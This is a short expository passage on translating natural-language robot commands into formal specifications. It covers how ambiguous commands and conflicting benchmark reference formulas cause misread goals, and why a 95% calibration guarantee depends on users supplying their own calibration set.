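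Ambiguous commands also lead to misread goals, even when no one makes a mistake. Sundarsingh and colleagues discuss a command that tells the robot to stay out of region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. This could mean that the robot can visit street 4 and make the delivery in either order, or that it must reach street 4 before starting the delivery. They intended the first reading, so they used it as the reference and count the second as an error. Wang and colleagues found 114 instructions in their benchmark that appear with conflicting reference formulas, so a translator that always gives the same answer to the same instruction will be marked wrong at least once on each of them.

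Sundarsingh and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may fail if the person who supplies the calibration formulas interprets commands differently from the person who uses the robot. For the 95% guarantee to apply to their own intentions, users would have to provide the calibration set themselves, pairing each command with a formula that correctly states what they want. The calibration set in these experiments had 200 commands.
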